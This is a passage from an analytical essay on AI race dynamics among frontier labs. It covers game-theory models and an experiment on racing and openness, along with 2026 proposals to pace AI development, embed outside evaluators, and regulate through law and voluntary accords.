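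In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two states and gets a result more favorable to openness. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. In the paper's main example, public knowledge becomes riskier once a lead of 0.1 (on a scale where safety runs from 0 to 1) gives about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, the larger effect is that states sometimes learn they are far apart and then compete less.

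Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them quickly. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik is an example of the opposite effect, because this public demonstration of Soviet progress in 1957 sped up the American satellite program. The cases fit the theory but hardly test it, because the authors picked them as illustrations.

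They expect a race to be more decisive in its late stages, or when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that description, a race to scale up a familiar kind of AI model could be decisive enough for the objection to apply.

### Which kind of openness the 2019 argument needs

In both of these models, rivals learn about each other's capabilities, not about safety. Trust in the 2019 paper is a belief about whether a rival tests its systems properly and whether it would delay or drop an unsafe one. The argument by Askell and colleagues therefore depends on openness about safety conduct, and the models' results on capabilities do not count directly against that kind of openness.

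Neither model lets rivals make an agreement and respond if someone breaks it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because states can make their own behavior depend on what others do. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

In practice, it is hard to share information about safety without also revealing capabilities. A company that publishes its tests for dangerous capabilities also shows its rivals how capable its model is. If companies agree to limit the speed of development, their capabilities are the evidence of whether they have complied. Such an agreement therefore requires them to disclose information that an agreement on testing standards could largely leave private. As a compromise, an evaluator could tell rivals only whether a company had stayed within the agreed limit,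 not how close it was to overtaking them.

Openness about conduct may not help either. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that learns its rival is being careful may see a chance to get ahead. Whether it takes that chance or is careful in return is partly an empirical question, and there is now a little evidence on it.

### How people respond to a rival's choices

The evidence comes from an experiment based on a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but risk a personal setback, and developers tend to imitate whoever does well. When the race is short and the final prize makes up most of the payoff, two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones. Both would be better off safe only if the risk of a setback exceeded 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe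 one to the prize, so safe behavior spreads only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these two figures the dilemma zone, where safety is better for all but most developers end up unsafe.

Some developers in the model start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy doesn't change the outcome of a short race. In a long race, it holds up better against unsafe developers than unconditional safety does when unsafe developers are unlikely to be caught and lose a round's earnings. When they are likely to be caught, unconditional safety does better. Reciprocity can make up for weak enforcement to some extent, but only if the race lasts long enough and rivals can see each other's moves.

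In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with human players, 338 of whom were in the main analysis. Pairs of people recruited online played rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each player could see the other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

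The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, before they added the 10% version. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The first result may be partly due to the rules, because one Unsafe choice is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe in a race of nine rounds, the average length. That choice carries a setback risk of only 7% in the 60% version and 10% in the 90% version, so the temptation to choose Unsafe once was strong in both.

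Other patterns emerged only from exploratory analysis, most clearly that players tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choice. When the two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind leads to risk-taking, the finding that gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When the leader had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these associations should be read as causal, since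 each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

Unlike companies, the players had no boards, investors or regulators to answer to. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not test situations where the harm is shared. When the maximum risk was 10%, there was no collective action problem, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more points (61 each) than two who always chose Safe (59 each).

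If companies respond as these players did, openness about conduct would give each company a good reason to stay safe, as the 2019 argument requires, because it would expect its rival to copy it. But a company that sees its rival make an unsafe decision could respond with one of its own, even if the rival's was a mistake.

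## Whether the leading AI companies of 2026 meet the conditions

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies followed one another toward safer development, at least in their promises. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

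Endorsements are cheap. Whether the companies act on them depends on the five conditions, and they meet some of these much better than others.

### Trust

Much of the leaders' support for a pause depends on what others do. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). On November 30, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A week later he said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China, and he thought the chances of that were "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

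These are the preferences of a player in a Stag Hunt, but they are only weak evidence that the companies are in one. A conditional promise does not require a company to do anything until others meet the condition, and a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also gain by making one, because it too would like its rivals to slow down.

The promise about evaluators is better evidence because outsiders can see whether a company keeps it. Anthropic offered its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, and by November it had begun working with them. Anthropic also let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety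 concerns*. From this, rivals learned that Anthropic was speeding up while it called for a slowdown.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's own staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that the money to match staff salaries would come from people with a stake in the company. METR's finding does not settle the matter, because news of rapid progress does little harm to a company about to sell shares, and a report that embarrassed the company would be a better test of independence.

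OpenAI has done something closer to cooperation in the 2019 paper's sense. It shelved a model planned for October because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is only one release, but OpenAI gave something up by shelving it, and rivals could see that.

Trust between countries is lower. In June Anthropic called on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days before. If Chinese developers see American calls for restraint as business strategy, they have little reason to respond.

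### Shared upside and shared downside

Some of the best evidence that companies see a common danger comes from their own staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. More than 1,100 people had signed when the letter came out in July, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, and 1,386 had signed by September 19. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

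The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but it does not commit anyone to slow down. It may still help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Askell and colleagues thought such knowledge could be critical for starting cooperation.

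There is less agreement about how serious or how close the danger is. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the slowdown, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. President Trump called the concerns exaggerated (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). In January, AI leaders at Davos disagreed about how near human-level AI was (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Askell and colleagues explain that such differences matter because a company that sees little danger expects to lose little by defecting, and a more cautious rival that knows this will trust it less.

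The upside depends on what a joint slowdown would achieve. Amodei believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time these waits would gain.

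| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automatable (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, built the models behind both sets of figures, so neither set independently confirms the other. But they suggest that the proposed wait would fall well short of Amodei's goal. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of almost six months. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years.

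### Exposure

Anthropic has run a small test of what a company loses by slowing down alone. It delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January.

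He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this slightly too low. Both can be right because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. But if the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, it is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a slowdown that put its position at risk.

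Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They had dipped below their offer price the week before, so the rise may have been partly a recovery, and investors may have agreed that the delay would cost little.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what a company would have done anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was due for a pause. An evaluator inside the company could answer that, and so would be useful even without the power to stop anything.

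A company can limit its exposure by making its rules conditional. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to say publicly that it was doing so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Such a clause makes it safer for a company to adopt strict rules. It may also deter rivals from defecting, as retaliation does in a repeated game, but it means that one company's lapse can lead others to relax their rules too.

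Exposure to China is harder to limit. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is long enough for a six-week delay, but not for the year or two he hopes to gain. He expects security measures and export controls to hold China back, and thinks China may limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. If he is wrong about both, the United States would lose its lead in any slowdown long enough to be useful.

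### Advantage

American companies are a few months apart, and Askell and colleagues expect the temptation to defect to be strongest in close races like this. Faster progress could increase that temptation. METR attributed much of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI, and a company that uses better models to build better models may be able to widen a small lead. Askell and colleagues note that gaps between companies would probably grow if development were extremely rapid. They add that a leader far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed, but a company would have to win the dangerous part of the race to gain such a lead.

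Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, reduce a defector's advantage by shortening the time it can charge more for a better product. But they also increase exposure, because customers can switch to them if American companies hold back. Hassabis proposed a US-led watchdog that would cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It would still need a way to enforce its rules on developers abroad.

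Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. Karpf had argued beforehand that Amodei's concern about safety was sincere but not strong enough to delay the sale. OpenAI put off its own offering beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei thinks that competition can also reward safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, careful companies draw staff away from careless ones, which lowers both exposure and advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects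 that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race on capabilities as well by staying in front.

In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. In 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic, which Karpf considered the current leader. This does not necessarily break the promise, since OpenAI can deny that Anthropic is close enough to AGI or sufficiently safety-conscious. Because OpenAI makes both judgments itself, its rivals have little reason to rely on the promise.

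### Safety standards and slowdowns

Pacing requires more of companies than the cooperation on safety described in the 2019 paper. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives in a given jurisdiction. Companies that agree to pacing restrict the capabilities they compete on, so each has more to gain by defecting and more to lose by cooperating alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators access, which is a step toward common standards. This access would make a slowdown easier to verify, but it does not require either company to slow down.

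Antitrust law also treats the two differently. An agreement to hold back products looks much more like a cartel than an agreement on a safety test, which leaves rivals free to compete to build the best product that passes. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He wants governments to grant a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety, though governments would not necessarily join the talks. Constantin points out that the European Union has no equivalent because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

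Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about anything a company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators, but not necessarily about a joint limit on speed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks, to be used until Washington provides leadership. Their suspicion has some basis, because an agreement among today's leading companies not to race each other could protect their profits as well as the public. An exemption limited to safety tests and incident reports would carry less of that risk than one that let companies negotiate how fast to advance.

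### Who should secure cooperation

Under Amodei's September plan, companies admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He says these three steps need not come strictly in order. His November essay proposes making more of this law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, and would let the government block any release, training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

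The five conditions make a fairly good case for rules of this kind. When a rule binds all of a company's rivals, the company doesn't have to trust them as much, because the penalty for breaking the rule reduces what a rival gains by defecting. Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing and pacing can both be equilibria at the same level of risk, so a government's credible public rule may determine whether companies expect racing or pacing. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

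Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal that includes China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei opposes pausing first. The two disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs and whether the American lead is long enough to provide it.

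David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf also suspects that Amodei's rules would favor Anthropic, since they would require rivals to adopt practices it already has. But he wants more state power over the industry and thinks the Federal Trade Commission could already be much more aggressive. He argues that banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects that without that threat, evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

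Karpf's comparison is a strong objection to Anthropic's voluntary step in September. It has less force against a law with penalties, although it still matters who writes the law. The companies do not agree on that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's June proposal for giving far more detail on preemption, which would override state laws, than on how to measure danger or who would assess it. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published its own, for government testing modeled on aviation safety.

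Government power without settled rules also causes problems. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Companies cannot judge how much they would lose by cooperating unless they can predict what the government will block.

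The main result so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Nvidia is taking part despite Huang's dissent, but the accord's deadlines concern safety practices, which are easier to accept than a limit on speed.

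Two US programs in other industries offer some evidence on how far voluntary schemes can go. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants and helps operators share good practices, and Responsible Care is the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Observers generally consider INPO the more successful. Askell and colleagues, who compare the two, suggest this may be because INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the program and impose meaningful sanctions.

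Two cases are too few to show that the regulator made the difference. When INPO began, most American nuclear operators were regulated monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they had little to gain by skimping on safety to get ahead of one another. They also had a strong shared downside, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies may have a similar shared downside, but they do compete for customers, so they probably need a regulator more than the nuclear operators did.
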